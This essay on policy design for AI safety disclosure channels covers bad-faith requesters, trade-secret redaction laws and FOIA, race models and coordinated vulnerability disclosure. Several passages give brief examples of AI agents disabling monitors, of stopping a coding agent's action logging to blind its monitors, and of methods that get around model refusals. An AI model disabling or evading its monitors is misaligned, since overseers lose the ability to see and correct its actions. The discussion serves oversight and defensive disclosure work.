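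Even that works only if the loser has money. The FTC found that Litigation PAEs typically created a new company for each group of patents and kept little or no working capital. A judge could order such a company to pay $300,000, and the defendant might collect nothing.

A bond solves this by making the claimant put up the money in advance. In Vermont, the target must persuade a court that the claimant has probably acted in bad faith. The court then sets a bond of up to $250,000 to cover the target's likely legal costs and damages. It can waive the bond if the claimant has enough assets to pay, or for another good reason. The New Hampshire General Court's *Bad Faith Assertions of Patent Infringement* copies this wording and the cap. A Vermont target that sues over bad faith and wins can recover its costs and damages, plus $50,000 or three times the total, whichever is greater.

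An Idaho court went much further against Katana Silicon Technologies, which sued the memory chip maker Micron in March 2022. The judge found that the suit was probably in bad faith and ordered Katana or its parent, Longhorn, to post an $8 million bond. They appealed, but the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, said it had no jurisdiction, according to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Dismisses Appeal of $8 Million Bond in Micron Patent Case* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Micron Keeps $8 Million Bond Under Idaho Anti-'Patent Troll' Law* (2026) reports that the judge refused to waive or reduce the bond in May 2026.

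More than four years after the suit began, the two sides were still fighting over the bond. If a judge misread a small inventor's case, a bond that size would also end it. It is still uncertain how far states can go, because patents are a federal matter. Roberts explains that Federal Circuit precedents may override state laws that do not require proof that a claim is objectively baseless.

### Naming whoever benefits

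The 18 Litigation PAEs (patent assertion entities) in the FTC's study had 297 affiliates that asserted patents. A defendant might receive claims from three companies without learning that the same people would profit from all of them.

Federal courts require a company in a lawsuit to name its parent and any publicly traded company that owns at least 10% of its stock. The FTC found that this requirement missed many of the relationships the agency had seen, and recommended a broader rule. The federal court in Northern California already has a broader rule, which requires parties to name anyone they know of with a financial interest in the dispute.

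A laboratory could ask requesters to sign a statement saying whether someone is paying them to ask, and who. A rival might lie, but a consultant or law firm would risk its reputation by signing a false statement. Anonymous critics could give this information to whoever passes on their question, rather than to the laboratory.

### What happened after states passed these laws

More than thirty states have followed Vermont. Because they passed their laws in different years, economists can compare companies in states that had a law with companies in states that did not yet have one.

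*Patent trolls and startup employment* (Appel, Farre-Mensa and Simintzi, 2019) found that the laws increased employment at high-tech startups by 4.4%, partly because the startups could raise money more easily. Dayani found that trolls afterwards filed fewer patent lawsuits against small and private companies, but not against other companies. The number of patent suits filed by everyone else did not change, which suggests that the laws did not deter ordinary patent owners from suing.

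The laws may also have made companies more open. *Patent litigation and narrative R&D disclosures* reports that companies wrote more about their research after their states passed anti-troll laws, especially companies that had been more exposed to trolls. The increase was smaller where competition was stronger. Laboratories might publish more if they worried less about bad-faith claims, though the intense competition between them would limit the effect.

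The laws also had a drawback. *Legal Shields, Hidden Costs* (Han, Yin and Rai, 2026) studied 900 information-technology firms between 2012 and 2019. The firms patented more, but the increase came from inventions that built on their existing work. Firms that expected higher compliance costs explored fewer new areas. These effects were concentrated in states with stronger disclosure and enforcement rules, and did not appear under the laws with penalty provisions. Requiring specific details may therefore matter more than threatening large penalties, but even paperwork can discourage people with legitimate claims.

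### Drug companies that petition against competitors

A filer can also profit from delay. Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA, the US drug regulator, to act on a drug. The FDA created the process in the 1970s so that ordinary people could raise concerns, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017). Companies that sell brand-name drugs also use it to ask for more tests before the FDA approves a cheaper generic version. A brand can lose 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of a generic's arrival, so every day of delay is valuable to the company.

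*Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) examined every petition against a pending generic from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them. The FDA denied 92% of all the petitions, up from 81% in the previous decade. It granted only 3% of the petitions that were longer than average, and 2% of those filed within six months of the expiration of a patent or similar protection. Teva filed eight petitions to delay generic versions of its multiple-sclerosis drug Copaxone. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on the contraceptive device Mirena expired.

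A denial does not prove bad faith, because an honest petitioner can be wrong. The timing of these petitions makes bad faith seem more likely. But timing would be a poor test for questions to an AI laboratory, because a rival and a worried researcher would both most want an answer in the week before a model's release.

Congress had already tried to stop this tactic in 2007 with a law that barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless public health required it. Petitioners had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had included all unfavourable information they knew of, and to state when they learned the main facts and who was paying them. The FDA could immediately reject a petition that was meant mainly to cause delay and did not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue.

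All the petitions that Carrier and Minniti studied came after these rules, so certification did not end the practice. A company can truthfully sign a weak petition. The FDA also approved six generics on the same day it denied petitions against them, which suggests that some petitions still caused delays.

According to *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, the 2007 law also gave the FDA 180 days to answer these petitions, and Congress later cut the limit to 150. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016) reports that the FDA generally met the deadline, but partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. The deadline was meant to limit the damage from competitors' petitions, but it gave them priority over the public's.

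### Whistleblowers who claim awards they did not earn

The SEC, the US financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases that their information helped to win. These awards attract applications from people who had nothing to do with the cases. Since 2020, the SEC can permanently bar someone from claiming awards after three frivolous applications. Its staff warn the applicant first, and an application withdrawn at that point does not count towards the three.

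The SEC's bar stops a person from applying for money but not from sending tips, so the agency can still hear from someone who has wasted its time before and later finds a real fraud. Connecticut's orders against vexatious requesters, by contrast, can block useful questions as well as abusive ones.

### Requests designed to provoke a refusal

Some filers want to be turned down. Schmitt and Malecha (2025) describe how opponents of the abortion drug mifepristone filed citizen petitions as a step toward challenging its approval in court. In Europe, a refusal can lead to a claim for compensation.

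A small German optician said this had happened to it in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), case C-526/24, before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A man in Austria signed up for its newsletter and, 13 days later, used the GDPR to request the personal data it held about him. The optician refused, citing press reports, blog posts and lawyers' newsletters that said he did this to one company after another and then claimed compensation. He denied any abuse and asked for at least €1,000.

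The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2026 that even a person's first request for access to their own data can be abusive. But the company must prove that the person wanted to create a claim for compensation, not to find out how it was using their data. *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026) explains that a public record of similar claims counts as evidence but is not enough on its own. Judges should also consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterward they made the request and how they behaved. According to the court's press release, *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026), a company that receives an excessive request may charge a reasonable fee instead of refusing. The German court still had to decide whether the man who made the request in this case had abused his rights.

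In the same judgment, the court confirmed that people can claim compensation when a company wrongly refuses a request. They must show that they suffered actual damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. These limits take away the profit from a manufactured claim but still leave companies a reason to answer honest requests.

The European Commission has proposed making requests easier to refuse by lowering the company's burden of proof to a "reasonable" standard, because the company cannot know the requester's intent, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The court's stricter standard seems safer for an AI laboratory, because a critic who has sent the same question to five laboratories may look like a serial claimant but may just be comparing their answers.

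### When the channel pays no settlement

Most safety questions give the sender no legal claim to money, which offers some protection against abuse and leaves little use for fee awards and large bonds. A laboratory can strengthen this protection by promising never to pay anyone to withdraw a question or complaint. That promise would make extortion pointless and stop the laboratory from buying a critic's silence.

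Requirements to give specific details and a statement of interest work well for AI safety disclosure channels because they take honest people little effort and do not require a court. The SEC's approach also works, as long as the laboratory withdraws only a privilege, such as a guaranteed reply within two weeks, and still reads the person's reports of danger.

The drug petitions suggest that a complaint should not automatically delay a model's release, because competitors would then have a good reason to file many of them. The release should continue unless an independent reviewer decides that the evidence justifies a delay.

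None of this does much about a rival that only wants the answer.

### Who gives up when asking costs money

Suppose an answer is worth $50 to a student who needs it for a thesis and $50,000 to a rival laboratory. A $200 fee would stop only the student. If the answer revealed a dangerous fault, it might be worth far more than $200 to the public, but the student would pay the whole fee and receive little of that benefit.

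Charging only bad-faith requesters works better. Suppose an independent reviewer identifies half of abusive requests and wrongly labels 2% of honest ones as abusive.

| Charge | Average cost to an honest requester | Average cost to an abusive requester |
|---|---|---|
| $200 fee | $200 | $200 |
| $200 deposit, returned unless the reviewer finds bad faith | $4 | $100 |
| $10,000 penalty after a finding of bad faith | $200 | $5,000 |

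The averages leave out two problems for poorer people. The student has to find $200 for the deposit, even if it is later refunded. And a 2% chance of losing $10,000 may terrify someone with $3,000 in savings, while a company can treat it as a routine expense. The rival would still gain more than it lost after an average penalty of $5,000, and a reviewer would probably catch far fewer than half of its polite, well-written questions.

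A refundable deposit is most useful against someone who files in bulk, because forty deposits of $200 tie up $8,000. It is fair to honest requesters if the first few requests are free, people who cannot afford it are exempt, and the money comes back even when the requester is wrong. Penalties require an identifiable filer with money to lose, so they would work badly against a shell company or an anonymous account.

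A laboratory could also follow Vermont's order of events and ask for no money until a requester is found to have probably acted in bad faith. It could then require a deposit for that requester's later requests. An independent body should make the finding and keep any forfeited deposits, because otherwise the laboratory would make money by calling its critics dishonest.

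## Withholding trade secrets without hiding safety information

A rival that only wants the information can afford any fee and may get past any identity check, so the laboratory's main remaining defence is to leave out the valuable parts. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets a laboratory decide what counts as a trade secret and remove it from the safety documents it publishes. The laboratory may therefore remove passages that outsiders need to judge whether a model is safe.

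### What counts as a trade secret

Under American law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it.

Hattingh (2025) writes in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost anything inside an AI laboratory could qualify as a trade secret, including a model's architecture, its training data, the amount of computing power behind it, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. If a laboratory spends $10 million on a training method that fails, knowledge of the failure can be a trade secret, because a rival that learns of it avoids the same expense.

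Even the existence of a capability can be a trade secret. Suppose a laboratory has a model that can do a month of research unaided, and has told nobody. A rival that found out would know such a model was achievable and might move staff to building one. A regulator would also want to know about that model before almost anything else.

A full answer to the question of how a laboratory monitors its agents would contain some strong trade secrets and some weak ones:

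| Information | How strong is the trade-secret claim? |
|---|---|
| The code of a monitoring classifier | Strong, if the company guards it |
| A cheap new way to test monitors | Strong, because rivals could copy it |
| Which research tasks the agents do | Often strong, because the tasks can reveal the company's plans |
| The share of test attacks the monitor missed | Arguable, because a rival could compare it with its own results |
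| The number of times an agent disabled a monitor | Weak, because a rival could do little with it except quote it in an advertisement |

*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that general descriptions are harder to claim as trade secrets than exact instructions, because they give competitors less to copy. A laboratory can usually say that people review its monitor's alerts within a day without revealing what triggers them.

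### Redactions that nobody checks

In a 2025 article, Hattingh examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois before any of them became law. All four let developers make whatever redactions they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, and none included a process for contesting a redaction.

Removing trade secrets can hide safety information even when the developer is honest. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which competitors could reproduce if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole procedure from its published framework. Readers would then know that the developer tests its models, but not whether the test is any good.

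A company can also claim secrecy for information that might not qualify as a trade secret. Often nobody knows whether it does until a court rules. Until then, a company that can plausibly call an embarrassing passage a trade secret has a strong incentive to redact it.

One of the two changes Hattingh proposes is a public-interest exception, which would stop a company from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could still withhold the information for another reason, such as security, and the law could exempt model weights entirely.

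The other is state review, in which the developer would send its redactions and its reasons to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer would get a hearing and a chance to suggest another way of informing the public, and would then publish a revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work somewhat like this, and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

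The two changes work much better together. State review alone would catch false claims, but the attorney general would have to approve the redaction of the efficient safety test, because it really is a trade secret. With only the exception, each company would decide for itself whether the public needs to know its secrets. The added work should be modest, since probably only a handful of companies count as large frontier developers and each has one framework to check.

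### What the states enacted

California adopted neither change, so SB 53 does not require any official to check a company's redactions. Hattingh notes that New York's RAISE Act also exempts trade secrets.

Illinois came closest to requiring outside review, because its law requires annual audits. An auditor who sees the original documents could catch a plainly false trade secret claim. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle ambiguous claims, which need evidence and legal argument.

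### The case for strong protection

If the state makes a company publish a trade secret, competitors will still know the secret even if a court later decides that the state was wrong. Companies pay for research partly because they expect to keep the results to themselves for a while. A laboratory that expected to lose its secrets might write less down or keep its safety documents vague.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has made this argument most forcefully, in a lawsuit against California. It says the state's training data disclosure law would expose "fiercely protected" secrets without compensation, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI says the information is worth billions of dollars.

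Developers can also argue that the public does not need the sensitive details because a regulator could read them in confidence. Hattingh accepts that confidential review might satisfy some of the public interest in training data. Letting companies redact trade secrets also protects the disclosure law itself, because it gives them less reason to challenge the law in court. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls SB 53's redaction rule a "safety valve".

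These are good arguments for protecting training methods and source code. They are much weaker for test results and incident counts, which competitors can't easily turn into a product. The argument about regulators also holds only if a regulator has asked for the details and has the staff to understand them.

### Why a promise of secrecy is hard to take back

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a trade secret can be property protected by this requirement.

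Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides. For part of the 1970s, federal law promised to keep such data confidential, but Congress then changed the law so that the EPA could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under the promise would be a taking, because the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. Data submitted after the change had no such protection, since Monsanto knew the new rules when it submitted the data.

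The Court did not forbid the EPA to publish the older data, but it said that Monsanto could seek compensation from the government. A promise of secrecy therefore makes later disclosure expensive, and a government that cannot predict the amount may decide not to disclose.

Companies have sometimes won without an explicit promise of secrecy. Massachusetts passed a law that would have let it publish the ingredients of tobacco products if this could reduce risks to public health. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for Philip Morris and struck the law down. Hattingh explains that the court inferred that tobacco companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had historically let them keep their ingredients secret.

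This makes today's redaction rules more important than they look. If California let laboratories withhold their safety-testing methods for ten years, then required publication in response to a disaster, the laboratories could argue that they had developed those methods in reliance on the old rule. Hattingh gives this as the main reason to include a public-interest exception from the start, even if no state official ever reviews a redaction.

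A legislature could also state in the law that it may later narrow the right to redact and that nobody should rely on that right. This would not settle every future lawsuit, but it would make it harder for anyone to argue that they reasonably expected permanent secrecy.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers training data rather than catastrophic risk, but it is the main test so far of whether a state can make AI companies publish information they consider secret. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are and whether they contain personal information. The law has no exception for trade secrets, and it applies to models released since 2022.

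xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, which Sokhansanj thinks weakens the claim that compliance must reveal anything valuable.

xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its property in two ways. Its bolder claim is that forced publication amounts to outright seizure. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won that argument about a trade secret. Its more conventional claim is that the law interferes with its property too much. To decide that, a court weighs the economic damage to the company, the public purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

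xAI's best point concerns older models. A company can avoid a new disclosure rule by staying out of California, but it cannot go back and withdraw a model it released in 2023. Hattingh responds that AI regulation was in its infancy when xAI did the work, so the company had no good reason to expect that regulators would leave it alone.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. A company that claims trade secrets in court must identify them precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge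 in the field. SB 53 sets no comparable standard for a company that redacts part of its safety framework.

xAI also claims that AB 2013 violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information. It came closer to winning on this point. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

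The company, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 18 November it asked the judges to reverse the ruling, and they had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes a brief supporting the law and its argument that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

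xAI's speech claim matters more to safety disclosures than its property claim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let companies redact trade secrets, so a ruling for xAI on the property claim might barely affect those laws. But redaction doesn't answer the objection that a state may not force a company to speak. If the appeals court required California to meet the strictest constitutional test, companies could use the same argument against mandatory safety frameworks and transparency reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry about this outcome. SB 53 would still be easier to defend than AB 2013, because preventing mass deaths is a stronger public purpose than helping people choose a chatbot.

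### After a secret reaches the government

A laboratory that gives information to a federal agency has to consider that someone may request it under FOIA. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use in its 2019 decision in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media.

The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from food stamps. A grocery trade association opposed the release. Since 1974, courts had usually treated commercial information as confidential only if there was evidence that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped this requirement. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government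 has promised to do the same, but it did not decide whether the promise is essential.

Suppose a laboratory tells a federal agency in confidence that its agents disabled a monitor 14 times last year. Under the old test, the laboratory would have had to show how a competitor could use that number to cause it substantial harm, which would be hard. Under the new test, it may be enough that laboratories normally keep such numbers private. The new test therefore favours industries that have always been secretive, much as the Philip Morris ruling did.

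Congress has somewhat limited agencies' power to withhold confidential records. Since 2016, FOIA has required agencies to release a record unless they can foresee that doing so would harm an interest the exemption protects. Some judges have cited that rule in again asking for evidence of harm. Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the confidential part, so they may have to release a date or a total even if they withhold the rest.

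A company can file a "reverse-FOIA" suit to try to stop an agency from releasing its information. The agency generally has to warn the company before the release. To win, the company must show that the decision to release was arbitrary or unlawful, which is hard to prove. The Justice Department's *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026) describes a June ruling that Joe Biden was unlikely to win such a suit over materials connected with his ghostwriter. A company might sue anyway, because even an unsuccessful case can delay publication, and information about a model's safety may be of little use once a newer model has replaced it.

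### Protect Democracy's requests

The first major attempt to use FOIA on federal oversight of frontier models has produced very little information. In June 2026, an executive order told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to two models worldwide. It then let only selected organisations use one of them, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In July, the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where it and AI companies share information about software vulnerabilities. In August, the White House announced that the review framework was finished, but it would not disclose the framework's contents.

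On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text and legal basis, the names of the participating companies, and similar records about GOLD EAGLE. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked for a fast answer, partly because a law that protects companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE was due to expire on 30 September. Otherwise, Congress would have to debate the law's renewal without knowing how the programme worked.

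El-Mallawany (2026) states in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* that the White House's cyber office said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The White House's science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked Protect Democracy to paste the text into an email. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued.

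In mid-September the government sent 132 pages, which the AI commentator Gary Marcus said revealed the framework "very partly" in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy also narrowed its requests. On 30 October the government identified 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

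| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and protection for internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Protection for internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential commercial information |

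The government used Exemption 4 only for the messages, because it said it had drawn up the lists of trusted partners from the laboratories' confidential customer lists. Customer lists are traditionally trade secrets, so the claim is plausible. But the partner lists also show which organisations got early access to powerful models with the government's approval, and Protect Democracy wants to know whether officials favoured particular companies. The government could perhaps have released the criteria for choosing partners without naming anyone.

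A better trade-secret rule would not have led to the release of the framework itself, because the government did not claim that it contained commercial secrets. The national-security claim looks odd because it applies to classified information, and the White House had acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified, according to El-Mallawany. The government may have classified it since, or that report may have been wrong. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

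### Commercial harm and faster rivals

A laboratory that says "publishing this would help our competitors" may mean that it would lose money. It may also mean that competitors would build dangerous models sooner or take less care. Anthropic made the second argument when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment of how fast its research was accelerating. (A later section examines those redactions.)

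Disclosing a trade secret can hurt its owner commercially but improve safety. In Hattingh's example, the inventor of an efficient safety test loses an advantage if rivals copy it, but everyone else becomes safer. A laboratory that keeps a good monitoring method secret to protect its sales may be making its competitors' models more dangerous. By contrast, publishing a recipe for training more capable models could both cost the inventor money and speed up everyone else's development.

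Asking whether a company would sell the information to a competitor at the right price is one way to tell a commercial objection to disclosure from a safety objection. If it would, its objection is commercial, and compensation or restricted access might solve the problem. If the company says that no responsible company should spread the method, it should also be refusing to license the method.

The argument about faster rivals also needs an independent judge more than the commercial argument does. A company can estimate what it would lose if a trade secret got out. It knows much less about what a rival would do with the same information, and it has a strong incentive to assume the worst.

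### What a race model shows

A laboratory that knows how far its rivals have got might act less safely, even if it learns none of their methods. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this possibility mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level.

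Each team gets 1 point for winning without a disaster and 0 if any team's AI causes one. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. With an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2. Solving the model gives the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
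|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, each could be far ahead or far behind, so cutting safety a little only slightly improves its chance of winning. That isn't worth the extra risk of disaster, so both choose complete safety. When a team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, so a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5.

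When both teams know everything, the gap between them determines the risk. If the leader is ahead by 0.25, its safety level can be at most 0.25, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 75%. If the leader is ahead by 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Public knowledge therefore makes close races very dangerous and one-sided races safe, and in this example the close races raise the average risk.

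More information can sometimes reduce risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capability ranges from 0 to 1, two teams that each know only their own capability face a 56% risk. The risk falls to 42% if they also know each other's, assuming the leader takes as many safety precautions as it can without giving the other team a reason to overtake. A less hostile rival would rather let the leader win safely than win recklessly itself. The risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, but a real laboratory can hardly avoid knowing how capable its own models are.

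Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager revisited the problem in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), using a model in which being ahead improves a competitor's chances without guaranteeing victory. Revealing capabilities can then increase or reduce the risk, depending on the conditions of the race. These models don't provide enough support for a general rule that laboratories should hide their progress for safety's sake.

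The assumptions in *Racing to the precipice* also limit what it can show about disclosure. Its model has one winner and each team chooses its safety level once, whereas laboratories release many AI systems and can change course. The model has no regulators, customers or journalists who might punish a reckless team, so it leaves out the main benefit of disclosure. It also assumes that learning about a rival's progress doesn't make anyone more capable.

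Anthropic worried about that last possibility, and a small change to the example shows why it could be serious. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.6, so it can maintain a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind, and the risk is 40%. If the leader publishes a method that cuts its lead to 0.2, the risk doubles to 80%. A monitoring method that reduced how much safety slows every team down would lower the risk, because a team could then be safer without falling behind.

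This supports a disclosure channel that withholds training methods, and perhaps precise measurements of research speed, but publishes incident counts and shares good safety techniques. The number of times agents disabled a monitor reveals little about which laboratory is ahead. A rival might learn something from it about how capable the agents are, but can learn far more by using the models a laboratory sells.

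A redaction meant to stop rivals from catching up should have an expiry date, because rivals may discover the same method within months. A laboratory could commit to reviewing each of these redactions every six months and having someone independent check whether the method is still secret.

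## When to release details that attackers could use

Keeping a security flaw secret is riskier than keeping a training method secret, because an attacker who finds the flaw independently can use it until somebody fixes it, and customers who don't know about it have no reason to protect themselves. Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable.

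### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make a laboratory's coding agent stop recording its actions, so that its monitors have nothing to read. Coordinated disclosure would normally go like this:

1. The researcher sends the laboratory a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The laboratory acknowledges the report and says who is handling it.
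3. Its engineers confirm that the flaw is real and decide how serious it is.
4. They write a fix and test it.
5. Both sides keep the details private while this goes on. This period is the embargo.
6. The laboratory releases the fix, and one or both sides publish an account of the flaw.

The early steps can be quick. Seven maintainers handle security reports for curl, free software for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In the blog post *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2025) says that someone replies within an hour on average, and that the team needs between a few hours and several days to assess a claim. If the flaw is real, the team and the reporter agree on its severity and work out a first patch together.

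The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers the parts of this process that outsiders see. It recommends that vendors publish a way to report flaws, acknowledge the reports they receive, keep the finder informed and issue advisories. It does not set a general deadline for publication, so a vendor can follow it and still leave a flaw open for a year.

### A deadline for both sides

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade before Google created the team, its researchers had let vendors choose when details of a flaw were published. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's (2019) explanation of its policy, which it has since updated. The team instead told vendors that it would publish the details after 90 days. By July 2025 it had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws, and vendors had released fixes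 in time for all but 95 of them.

This was not a controlled experiment. Project Zero's reports are unusually good, and vendors know that Google will publish the details if they miss the deadline. A student who sets the same deadline might get a slower response.

A 90-day deadline also restricts the person who found the flaw. Having committed to it, they can't demand money by threatening to publish sooner, or quietly agree to wait longer as a favour to the vendor. Both sides know the date before they can argue about how embarrassing the flaw is. Project Zero extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. If a vendor refused to fix a flaw, the team published the details immediately, which gave vendors a reason to consider reports carefully before dismissing them.

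In November 2026 Project Zero made the rule stricter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would publish a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Previously, if the vendor met the deadline, users got another 30 days to install the update before the details came out. Project Zero dropped this extra period because attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

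Faster attackers justify a shorter embargo. To illustrate, the table gives the chance that an attacker independently finds a flaw before the embargo ends, assuming a daily chance of either 0.5% or 2%. Both rates are invented.

| Length of embargo | 0.5% chance each day | 2% chance each day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | 45% |
| 60 days | 26% | 70% |
| 90 days | 36% | 84% |

At the higher rate, a 90-day embargo mostly keeps the flaw from defenders. But if the vendor needs 60 days to write a fix, publishing after 30 gives every attacker the details a month before the fix is ready. Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because vendors raised this problem. Vendors also warned that they might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and that a company might stop trying to meet a deadline it found impossible.

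A vendor or finder can reveal that a flaw exists long before revealing how it works. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A laboratory could do the same by announcing, for example, that it received a report about its coding agent on 3 March and will publish details by 1 June. If it missed that date, outsiders would know which details to ask for.

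### Flaws in AI models

A method of getting around one model's refusals may also work on models from several other companies, and telling all of them makes the embargo harder to keep. If ten companies receive a report and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. If each has a 90% chance of finishing its fix within 90 days, there is a 35% chance that all ten will. An embargo that waits for the slowest company could therefore last a very long time.

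Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the vendor that has to write the fix, because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slower repairs. That rule is less helpful when ten laboratories each have to fix their own model. But sharing gives every recipient early knowledge of its competitors' weaknesses, so a laboratory might want the reports for reasons unrelated to its own users' safety.

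An AI flaw may also have no complete fix, because a reworded attack may still work on a model trained to refuse the original version. Suppose a laboratory's changes cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 4%. The model is much safer against a casual user, but a patient attacker would still succeed about once in every 25 attempts.

A deadline remains useful in that situation because it makes the laboratory report how far it has got. Publishing the exact attack would be reckless if it still worked. The laboratory could instead publish the type of flaw, the affected models and the success rates before and after its changes, and share the working examples only with people who test defences. (A later section sorts safety information by hazard in more detail.)

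When to release details depends partly on how people get the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, but outsiders may then have trouble checking the fix because they can't reproduce the original attack or tell which version they are using. If people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall their copies, so the flaw remains in any copy that isn't replaced.

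Sometimes the dangerous discovery is a capability of the model rather than a bug in it. A model that is good at finding security holes in banking software may be working as its developer intended. The developer can restrict who uses it, but the banks have to fix the holes. The people who need the warning may have no relationship with the developer. The 2024 proposal for a government office to receive reports of dual-use capabilities addressed this problem.

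### What laboratories have adopted since 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard reports and rules of conduct for outside researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI. It asked developers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and to give good-faith researchers legal protection. It also called for a shared system that would pass each report to every affected company.

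Laboratories have adopted the easiest part, which is a reporting form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found forms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the OpenAI and Anthropic forms existed. The forms also differ in what they cover. Google, for example, recognised four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three through its vulnerability programme.

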